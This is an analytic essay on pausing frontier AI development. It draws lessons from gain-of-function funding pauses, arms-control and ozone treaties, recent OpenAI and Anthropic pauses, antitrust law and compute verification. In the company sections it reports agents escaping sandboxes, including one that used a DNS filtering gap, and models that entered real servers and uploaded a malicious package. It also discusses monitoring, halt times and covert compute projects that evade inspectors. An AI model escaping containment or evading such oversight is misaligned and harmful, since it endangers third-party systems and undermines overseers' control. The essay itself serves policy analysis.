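In gain-of-function research, scientists give a germ new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to learn what threat it might pose. In October 2014, after safety lapses at American laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy. Officials allowed six months for advice and three for drafting the policy, and aimed to finish within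 a year.

The US pause on funding gain-of-function research lasted 38 months. According to *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, an advisory board commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits and finished its recommendations in June 2016. The health department published a framework with eight criteria for funding 18 months later, on 19 December 2017. The NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause the same day.

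Anyone could verify that condition, but it required only that a policy exist. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University told CIDRAP he would have liked to see the framework working before the pause ended. Epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch noticed a loophole in the requirement that no safer, equally effective method be available. A scientist could meet this requirement by asking a question so narrow that only the dangerous experiment would answer it.

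The department had reviewed only three proposals under the framework when GAO, Congress's audit office, examined it in 2023, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. Scientists may have proposed little such work, or agencies may have seldom referred it for review. Outsiders still have trouble finding out why. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that the department does not consistently disclose how it weighs the risks or how many projects involve these pathogens.

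Some researchers found other work during the pause. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin looked for mutations that help bird flu multiply in mammalian cells, using a method that needs no live virus. Once the pause ended, he planned to propose testing how those mutations affect virus replication. This work was safer than the restricted experiments, but it also helped prepare for them. AI researchers could similarly use a halt to collect ideas to test afterward.

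President Trump ordered a second pause on 5 May 2025, a day before new oversight rules were due to take effect. He ordered a suspension of funding for dangerous projects and a replacement for the rules within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The magazine Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadline had passed without a policy. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

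The new policy bans federal funding for seven kinds of enhancement if the result could seriously harm society. An independent body will review borderline projects, normally within 90 days. The suspension continues until that body exists and the agencies have written their own guidance, due by mid-January 2027. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, 40 projects are on hold as a result. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the vague wording could make the policy either too loose or too strict.

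In both pauses, the restriction stayed in place while officials missed their deadlines, so scientists bore most of the burden of the delay. A restriction that stays in place by default therefore needs a deadline that reviewers have some reason to meet.

### Limits with an end date

Dates and withdrawals have ended most of the arms agreements in the table.

| Agreement | In force from | Planned duration | Notice to leave | Outcome |
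|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | August 1923 | To the end of 1936 at least | Two years | Ended in December 1936 after Japan's notice |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | March 1970 | 25 years, then a decision | Three months | Permanent since 1995 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | October 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | United States left in June 2002 |
| START | December 1994 | 15 years, with possible extensions | Six months | Expired in December 2009 |
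| New START | February 2011 | Ten years, plus up to five | Three months | Expired in February 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal | January 2016 | Main limits for 10 to 15 years | No clause | United States left in May 2018 |

In 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington limiting their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The treaty required the first three to dispose of every capital ship, finished or unfinished, that it did not let them keep (archive of Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO, 1924).

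The Washington Naval Treaty lasted a little over 13 years. The UK Parliament's treaty record shows that the five powers ratified it on 17 August 1923 and that it ended on 31 December 1936. Finke's survey in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* gives its length as about 14 years in one place and 24 in another. The official print in the National Library of New Zealand shows that 31 December 1936 was the earliest the treaty could end, and that its limits would have continued until one of the powers gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty on that date, which ended the limits for all five powers.

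The drafters had tried to prevent a gap between treaties by scheduling talks. A further treaty, signed in London in 1930, called for a conference in 1935 to write a replacement, as another print in the National Library of New Zealand shows. Japan walked out of that conference. Some of the other countries signed a treaty in 1936 that planned a successor conference for 1941, but by then Europe was at war. Scheduling a conference can get governments to meet, but it does little to help them agree if their aims have diverged.

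The Washington treaty restrained battleship building for more than a decade, but navies moved some of the effort elsewhere. They built large cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit, and the United States and Japan converted unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, which the treaty allowed. Two of the Japanese conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. Carriers proved more powerful than battleships and displaced them. A plan that moves AI researchers to work considered safer could similarly end up advancing a more dangerous technology.

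START and New START limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. START expired fourteen months before New START took effect, and in between, neither country had a treaty right to inspect the other's missiles. In 2021, the governments extended New START two days before it would have lapsed. Inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the main limits. For its last six years, the treaty limited weapons without inspections, its most intrusive form of verification. An AI agreement could guard against this by automatically tightening its limit if inspections stop.

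The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran capped centrifuges for ten years, and enrichment levels and uranium stockpiles for fifteen. Certain other restrictions would end after eight years, or earlier if international inspectors concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. This pairing of a date with evidence is unusual and worth copying, although these restrictions would end after eight years whatever the inspectors found. Critics said that Iran could wait for the limits to expire and then expand its program legally. Their argument helped to end the deal long before the main limits expired. The United States left in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019.

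The deal's procedure for restoring sanctions worked as its drafters intended. If a party complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025, over the objections of Russia and China. The procedure favors caution, unlike the 30-day rule in MIRI's draft treaty. But snapback restored only the sanctions and could not remove what Iranian engineers had learned in the meantime.

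### Withdrawal clauses

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two sites each for defences against long-range missiles, and in 1974 they reduced the limit to one. Either country could leave if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. The treaty had lasted almost 30 years when President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal, citing the danger of attack by terrorists or rogue states and the changes since the Soviet collapse. The country that wants to leave decides which events are extraordinary, so such a clause does little to restrain a powerful country that has come to want the forbidden technology. It does give the other parties some warning and make leaving politically harder.

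The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, has a similar withdrawal clause that requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, then suspended it one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. It announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and argued that only one day of the notice period remained. Many members do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States still counts North Korea as violating the treaty, Finke notes. But North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

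Drafters of an AI agreement could easily close this gap by requiring a suspended notice period to restart in full. Deciding what a departing country must give back is harder. North Korea left with a reactor, spent fuel and trained engineers. A country that left an AI agreement might take with it the models and methods it had developed as the agreement's ceiling rose.

The same treaty also shows that a scheduled decision can work in an agreement's favour. Its members had to decide after 25 years whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely, and in 1995 they made it permanent.

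### The ozone agreements

The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries only to research. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. In 1990, they agreed to stop almost all production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for richer countries.

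The protocol made this tightening routine. Its members must review the controls at least every four years, after expert panels report on the science and the available technology. If consensus fails, a qualified majority can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list, and the change binds all members without new ratification. Adding a chemical still requires each country to ratify. For AI, an equivalent rule would let the parties lower an existing compute cap by vote but require full consent for a new type of limit. Great powers may well refuse to be outvoted on what they consider vital to their security, and none of the nuclear treaties in the table has such a rule for tightening its limits.

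Countries could afford to cut CFCs because chemical companies could sell replacements and richer countries paid poorer ones to switch. The first replacements also damaged the ozone layer, though less, and the members of the Montreal Protocol later set dates for phasing them out. The next group didn't damage the ozone layer but warmed the climate, and in 2016 the members agreed to reduce those as well. The members found both problems through regular reviews. No country has left either agreement.

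### Where the comparisons with AI fail

AI changes much faster than anything these agreements covered. Japan's first battleship after the Washington treaty, *Yamato*, took four years to build, so rivals given two years' notice could respond before new ships reached the sea. A country leaving an AI agreement could restart training in existing data centres at once. Slow review would also be a problem. NIH took two and a half years to make its first general revision of the DNA guidelines. Over that time, the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall about 16-fold at the rate in MIRI's draft treaty, and about 300-fold at Epoch AI's best guess. The first gain-of-function pause is a more worrying precedent, because its advisers alone needed 20 months, longer than the whole takeoff in the AI Futures Project's example.

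The biological pauses also cost little money. Berg and colleagues wrote in 1975 that nobody had yet found a practical use for gene splicing. Few private laboratories used it, and NIH could enforce its rules by withholding grants. The gain-of-function policies have also relied on control of funding, and the 2026 policy leaves privately funded work to future legislation. Frontier AI companies do not depend on research grants, and their investors expect stronger models. The ozone agreements are a closer comparison because CFC production was a large and profitable industry, but refrigerators work as well with other coolants. Customers who want a more capable general AI have no equally good substitute, although existing models and specialised tools would meet part of the demand.

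Battleships and missile silos are hard to hide, and even small violations of the ozone treaty leave traces in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for years, and later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. Biological weapons programs are easier to hide. In June 1982, the NIH committee decided it did not need to ban the use of recombinant DNA for weapons because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already did. The Soviet Union had joined that convention, which has no inspections, but was secretly developing such weapons at the time. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation a decade later.

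Limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on missiles but easier to verify than limits on biological weapons. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can count. The largest cluster that the draft agreement leaves unmonitored has sixteen chips and cost about $500,000 in 2025. As algorithms improve, smaller clusters can do more, and the verification problem becomes more like the one that defeated the Biological Weapons Convention.

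Whether a limit holds depends more on how many parties could break it than on how many have joined it. Two countries were enough to control missile defences, and five navies built most of the world's battleships. Almost every country has joined the ozone agreements, but a fairly small number of companies made the ozone-depleting chemicals. AI looks similar for now, with a few companies in two countries at the frontier. MIRI's team expects that to change, and estimates that an agreement between the United States and China without worldwide enforcement would probably hold for only a couple of years before someone else caught up.

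## First steps by a company or a single country

No international agreement limits frontier AI, and governments may need years to negotiate one. In the meantime, a company can pause its own work, and a country can make rules for the companies inside its borders. By December 2026, companies had paused their own work several times, on a small scale, but no country had required a pause.

### OpenAI's two pauses

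OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, attributes the company's first interruption to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra, a model then in preparation, might reach the Critical level of hacking ability under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for dangerous capabilities. The company had said on 7 August that it could not rule this out, and it paused some work and slowed Astra down, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026), the company announced on 18 August a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model practises tasks and earns a reward when it succeeds.

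By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It was the first model the company had placed at this level. OpenAI responded by strengthening the safeguards for Astra's release, but did not end the project.

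The second interruption began on 20 September. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how an AI agent got out of a closed environment during a task that involved finding information. The agent used its search tool, then tried and failed to reach search engines directly. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and used that gap to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

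OpenAI considered this incident less serious than the first but responded more broadly. It stopped training and evaluating its newest models, and stopped running them with software tools. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers remained available. The company also abandoned the training run that had produced the agent, although that run already penalised such escapes, and planned a new one with more alignment measures.

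The pause ended on 1 October, after eleven days. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had tightened its security and barred frontier training from the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, adds that its strongest models now continually test the containment, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes a person to learn that something is wrong, which was 18 minutes in September.

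During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treated full safety cases as a distant goal, so the standard for resuming was closer to a list of repairs than to a demonstration that the next run would be safe.

OpenAI set the threshold, judged whether Astra had crossed it and decided when its own repairs were good enough. It had already misjudged its repairs once, when the upgrades it made after the Hugging Face attack proved insufficient (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). The second escape came less than five weeks after the August announcement.

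Outsiders could verify very little. In August, METR had published an investigation of the July Hugging Face incident, but confirming that training had stopped in September was a different task. Customers saw no change, and eleven days without a new model is normal. The best evidence that the pause was real is that OpenAI had little to gain from announcing a second failure in three months. That is a reasonable basis for believing one company about eleven days, but a poor one for believing a claim of a year-long pause, because a company could gain much more from a false claim.

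### What companies promised in writing

In 2023, companies first wrote down the conditions under which they would stop development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September, committed the company to pause training whenever its models' abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework followed in December and allowed further work on a model only if safeguards kept its risk below the level it called Critical. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold that each company would set for itself.

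Later versions of the companies' safety policies made more allowance for competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 revision lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic's policy had a similar exception. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone. Its new policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

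The same reasoning appears in Anthropic's June call for a pause mechanism. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company attached strict conditions. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop together, under verification, because a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind and achieve much less. This argument is sensible for long pauses, but it also means that a company can support a pause in principle for years without ever having to begin one.

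So the written promises became weaker just before the first real interruptions. The Preparedness Framework contributed to the August interruption, but an accident caused the September one, and no published threshold required Anthropic's delay in November. This suggests that companies will stop for a few weeks to repair a specific fault, regardless of their policies, and that the policies have not yet made anyone stop for longer.

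### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay was an attempt to slow development before an accident forced a slowdown. He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. In the first, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this step and asked governments to require it of the other companies.

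In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. In the third, the United States and other democracies seek an arrangement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they can verify it. The evaluators come first because the other steps depend on them. If a company promises its competitors that it will slow down, they need someone inside the company who can confirm that it has.

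Amodei argues for a late pause and believes the right time has come. He says slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. That year's models could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

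He gives two reasons for urgency. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mostly through recursive self-improvement. The second is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved like fanatics, sacrificing themselves so the group would succeed. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If his personal forecast is right, the danger could arrive between March and September 2027, well before most treaties could take effect.

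Amodei's version of pacing would let training and technical progress continue while companies take enough time to align and protect each model and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. By November he was calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His plan therefore has no stage in which frontier training stops, and it lacks the conditions for easing restrictions that a staged pause needs. It could still provide the inspectors and habits that a later pause would rely on.

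Critics object to who is making the proposal as much as to what it contains. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's admission that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that his company is winning the race and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. This objection is strongest against the second step, in which the leading companies would help set limits for everyone. It is weaker against the first step, because a company is less able to police itself in private when evaluators can report what they find.

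### What Anthropic has done alone

Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. In November, METR found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A panel would need this kind of measurement to declare that an intelligence explosion had begun, and this one came from outside the company. But Anthropic still chooses which outsiders can assess its models. White reports that it decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing.

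Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs over the summer and disclosed three cases in which Claude models got out of a badly configured test environment, 北京商报 reports. Models scanned the public internet, entered real servers and uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The two affected companies did not notice until Anthropic told them. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze the configuration of some reinforcement learning environments and suspended training it considered non-essential.

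The delay Amodei announced on 30 November went further. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. More than 100 technical staff, including several of the most senior leaders of capability research, are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, joining dozens who moved earlier. These details come from *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

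| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Hugging Face break-in; evidence of Astra's hacking ability | An agent reached the internet from a closed environment | No incident; the company wanted more time for security and alignment |
| What stopped | Some reinforcement learning | Training and evaluation of the newest models, and their use with tools | Pretraining of the next model |
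| Length | Two weeks | Eleven days | At least six weeks |
| Who decides on restarting | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the wait may get longer. It is a short version of the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, and The Straits Times notes that it is also far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends.

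Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, can hardly find words for the offer. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, when the only safe course was to stop. After reading the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months. Both totals overstate the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait.

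The two-week wait has some value as a trial, because a rule that Anthropic cannot apply for two weeks is unlikely to work for nine months. The main practical doubts about the nine-month rule were how to decide when a model's training has finished and which work counts as capability research. Anthropic will now have to decide both, and METR's evaluators could check its decisions.

Anthropic's shares, first sold to the public earlier in November, were up about 8% on the morning of the announcement. One morning's trading proves little, and other news may have moved the price, but the rise doesn't support the idea that shareholders would punish a six-week delay. Pressure from investors is the usual explanation for such small steps, and The Straits Times describes companies as torn between that pressure and safety.

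Rivals are a more serious constraint. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead could take two such delays before the next one caught up. He hopes to ease this pressure through what he calls a race to the top, in which good practices attract the best staff and competitors copy those practices. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting tactic but doubts the strategy, because a company that leads by example also pulls its competitors towards superintelligence.

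So far, competitors have been quickest to copy the practice that burdens them least. Within days of Amodei's first essay, Altman promised to accept embedded evaluators. Evaluators reduce a company's privacy somewhat but don't slow its work. A voluntary delay does, and it gives competitors time they can use, so the race to the top is likely to work less well for pauses than for inspections.

### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

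If the leading companies all delayed by the same six weeks, none would fall behind the others. But an agreement to do so might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between competitors to produce less is a classic example. Customers could argue that a joint pause harmed them by delaying a better model, and companies that lose such a case can owe their victims three times the damage.

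Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. An American society of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is dangerous. Claims of good intentions can also be suspect. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay the equipment, and they settled without a trial.

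Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing alignment research is relatively safe, because a 1984 law requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research and limits the damages if the partners register it. Common testing standards are probably defensible too. Agreements to cap capability or not to train before a set date are much riskier, and they would slow development most.

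There are three ways to address the problem. An independent auditor could set each company's rules separately, as Alaga and Schuett suggested for their cycle of pauses, though that only reduces the risk. Congress could exempt pacing agreements from competition law. It could also order every company to slow down, so they would not need an agreement. Companies may lawfully lobby together for such an order even if they could not lawfully agree on the same limit in private.

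Companies have asked for the exemption, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". A broad exemption would be open to abuse. Three or four companies allowed to discuss how fast to advance could also agree to divide the market, or write safety rules that only the largest could afford. A direct order from Congress avoids this risk. If Congress prefers an exemption, the exemption could cover only named limits, expire after a year or two, and require a public official at every meeting.

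### Other companies and the US government

Attitudes changed a good deal between June and September. Two days before Anthropic first called for a pause mechanism, OpenAI argued in a policy document that elected governments, not a single company, should set the pace. Altman had earlier described Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing", according to Fudan University. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus said Anthropic's evidence showed faster programming under human supervision, which is very different from AI that improves itself. Anthropic released two new frontier models five days after its appeal.

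The Hugging Face disclosure came next. In early September, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that laboratories might have to slow down as automated research advanced and monitoring became less reliable (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*, 2026). When Amodei's essay appeared, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it, though White reports that Hassabis wanted to reconsider parts of the plan. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent evaluators but put more emphasis on spreading AI's benefits widely, and warned against control by a handful of organisations.

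OpenAI has since adopted the word. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, OpenAI supports joint action by laboratories, along with government measures that change their incentives and help with monitoring, and promises detailed proposals later. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. The limits would change over time, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. That resembles a rising capability ceiling, though nobody has yet said where the first ceiling should be.

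The US government has been much less supportive. An executive order of 2 June favoured voluntary partnerships over compulsory approval of new models. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect its own position. In September, Trump refused to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier*, a TechRadar article with the same title as the employees' statement, reports that he said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

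His administration has nonetheless taken two steps that a pause would need. During a state visit in September, it agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A White House document called the Accord on Super Intelligence also recommends industry-wide measures similar to embedded evaluators, as Amodei notes with approval. Neither step limits what a company may train, but they suggest that officials who reject the word "slowdown" may still accept the measures needed for one.

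Amodei now wants Congress to pass a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. A company would assess the risks each time it started training a new frontier model or using one internally. States could go further in most areas, and following the law would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both of those points.

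The chances of a law have improved. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), and Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions on AI development. But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Provisions similar to what the White House already recommends, such as evaluators, are therefore more likely to become law than a speed limit.

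### China's response

Amodei's September essay described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the United States and the world. Responding to that part, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the appeal fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook" and said confrontation would disrupt the global governance of AI. White adds that China has no plans to slow its own AI development. At a summit of the BRICS group of large emerging economies the same weekend, Xi promoted a shared cloud platform for training and developing AI.

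The criticism has some basis. Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on exports of AI chips, and in November he endorsed further bills on chips. To Beijing, a plan that asks both countries to slow down while one denies hardware to the other can look like a way to lock in an American lead. American supporters of the restrictions answer that the lead is what allows the United States to slow down. Both descriptions are accurate, so a slowdown combined with export restrictions will be hard to negotiate.

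Chinese academics at Fudan University raised further doubts. Their analysis notes that Anthropic appealed for a pause three days after it filed confidentially for its stock market launch, at a valuation near a trillion dollars, and suggests that a reputation for safety helps justify that valuation. It also argues that companies could claim to have slowed down while continuing in private data centres, and that AI would advance by several generations while diplomats wrote the agreement. These are practical objections, and people who favour a pause raise most of them too. The attention to verification suggests that the analysis does not dismiss the whole idea as propaganda.

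Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, warned in September that AI could threaten the Communist Party through cyberattacks and biased information, and called for stronger protection. None of these officials offered to pause if American companies did the same. The incident hotline is the closest the two governments have come to a reciprocal measure. It matches the first stages of MIRI's hypothetical path, in which rivals exchange information before they accept limits.

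### Whether one country should go first

The main argument for acting first, made by the AI Futures Project, is that a domestic slowdown would slow China too. Chinese companies would have less to steal and less to copy through distillation (training one model on another's answers). The time gained depends on how fast a rival could move without a leader to follow.

Acting first would also teach officials how long it takes to audit a company's compute, which definitions lead to disputes, and how companies try to get round the rules. They could correct mistakes by amending a regulation instead of renegotiating a treaty. American negotiators could then show Chinese inspectors a working system, which is easier to evaluate than a proposal. The negotiators would also avoid the awkwardness of asking another country to accept limits that American companies had never had to meet.

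The argument against moving first is that the leader may lose its lead before anyone else agrees to stop, and that it gives up a concession it could have traded. If American companies have already slowed down, China benefits whether or not it signs an agreement, and may wait to see what more it can get without giving anything in return. *Pacing the Frontier* quotes John Strand of the firm Black Hills Information Security, who thinks that limits adopted by individual companies or countries will be hard to maintain until both governments and the main laboratories negotiate together.

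A country that limits AI development first can keep some bargaining power by making its limit depend on what its rivals do. In one version of the AI Futures Project's risk ceiling, the United States would first set the limit at the level of risk it could achieve alone, then tighten it if China adopted similar rules or loosen it if China sped up. American negotiators could therefore offer a tighter limit or threaten a looser one. The weakness is that the limit would loosen as the race sped up, which is when the danger is greatest. Either government could also use exaggerated reports about the other to justify loosening its own limit.

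The objection that acting alone gives up a lead applies to only some of the measures. Embedded evaluators, records of how companies use compute and better protection of model weights reduce a lead little or not at all, and better security probably increases it. A government can require these measures without waiting for other countries. A limit on capability, however, shrinks the lead further with every month that the rival keeps working. It makes sense for one country to impose such a limit alone only after its companies can protect their models from theft, and only for as long as its lead allows.

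## Keeping rivals in the agreement as compute grows

A country can slow down alone only while its lead lasts. If its rival stops too, the gap stays the same and that limit disappears. But a pause on training does not stop companies from buying chips, which they can use to serve customers and later switch to research. If compute doubles every six months, a government that starts cheating two years into a pause has sixteen times the compute it had on the first day, and can close the same gap much sooner. The response window, the time its rival has to act, therefore shrinks even if everyone has followed the rules until then and no model has improved.

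### How inspectors would check a pause

Inspectors have to confirm that known data centres do only what their owners declare, and that nobody has hidden others. They would start with the chips because, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), large clusters are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Each country would declare its chips, and inspectors would compare the declarations with chipmakers' sales records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says inspectors could begin visiting data centres immediately to count chips and install cameras that show whether any leave. Using chips that can prove their own location would require fewer visits but more engineering.

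Counting chips does not show what they are being used for. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes how the operator of a cluster could prove to an auditor that no undeclared work ran on it. The operator must be unable to tamper with the evidence, and the operator's claims must be consistent. A separate check would still be needed to confirm that the declared work was allowed.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* considers it insufficient for countries that distrust each other to verify only the total compute used to train a model, or the split between training and inference. Reinforcement learning can look like ordinary inference because it consists largely of running a model on practice tasks. Auditors would therefore need to examine individual jobs, for example by repeating a random sample of them on machines they trust.

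The verification equipment looks affordable. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial hardware at a few billion dollars, and the later cost at perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects political resistance to cause much more trouble for detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons. A pause on frontier training is therefore easier to verify than a ban on military AI. Research done now would make verification cheaper and reduce its security risks.

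### What the missing chips could do

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten explains that most are in data centres that are too large and use too much electricity to hide, and that sales records would reveal many of the others. The group calculates that a government using the remaining 1.5% for a covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

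A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If a covert project held 1.5% of the world's chips, and an unrestrained industry would have used half of all chips for research, the project would have about a thirty-third of the industry's research compute. Forethought quotes an estimate from the group that each tenfold change in compute changes the speed of an intelligence explosion about fivefold. The covert project would then be about 12 times slower, and a takeoff that would have taken the industry 18 months would take the project about 17 years. With the sixfold change in Larsen's estimate, it would take 23 years. If research speed instead rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, it would take a little under nine years. Published research would shorten the takeoff in all three cases, because the covert project could use each new algorithm without having to discover it.

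It could also use models other people had trained. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the group's argument that the weights of frontier models should not be published because a covert project with a sufficiently capable model could go from top-expert AI to superintelligence very quickly. In the group's default forecast, that step takes two months.

Smuggling provides real-world evidence of how well governments can track chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute and more than the roughly 500,000 that a covert project has in one branch of the 2040 scenario.

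The comparison somewhat understates how well inspectors could do. The Chinese government may know about chips hidden from the US government, and a deal would require it to declare them. The scenario also assumes a world stock equivalent to about 200 million H100s by 2029, of which 660,000 is only 0.3%. Chips smuggled earlier would become a small share of the total if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory. But 98.5% is too optimistic for China if smuggling continues at anything like its past rate until the deal begins.

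### Compute, capability and safety in Gan's model

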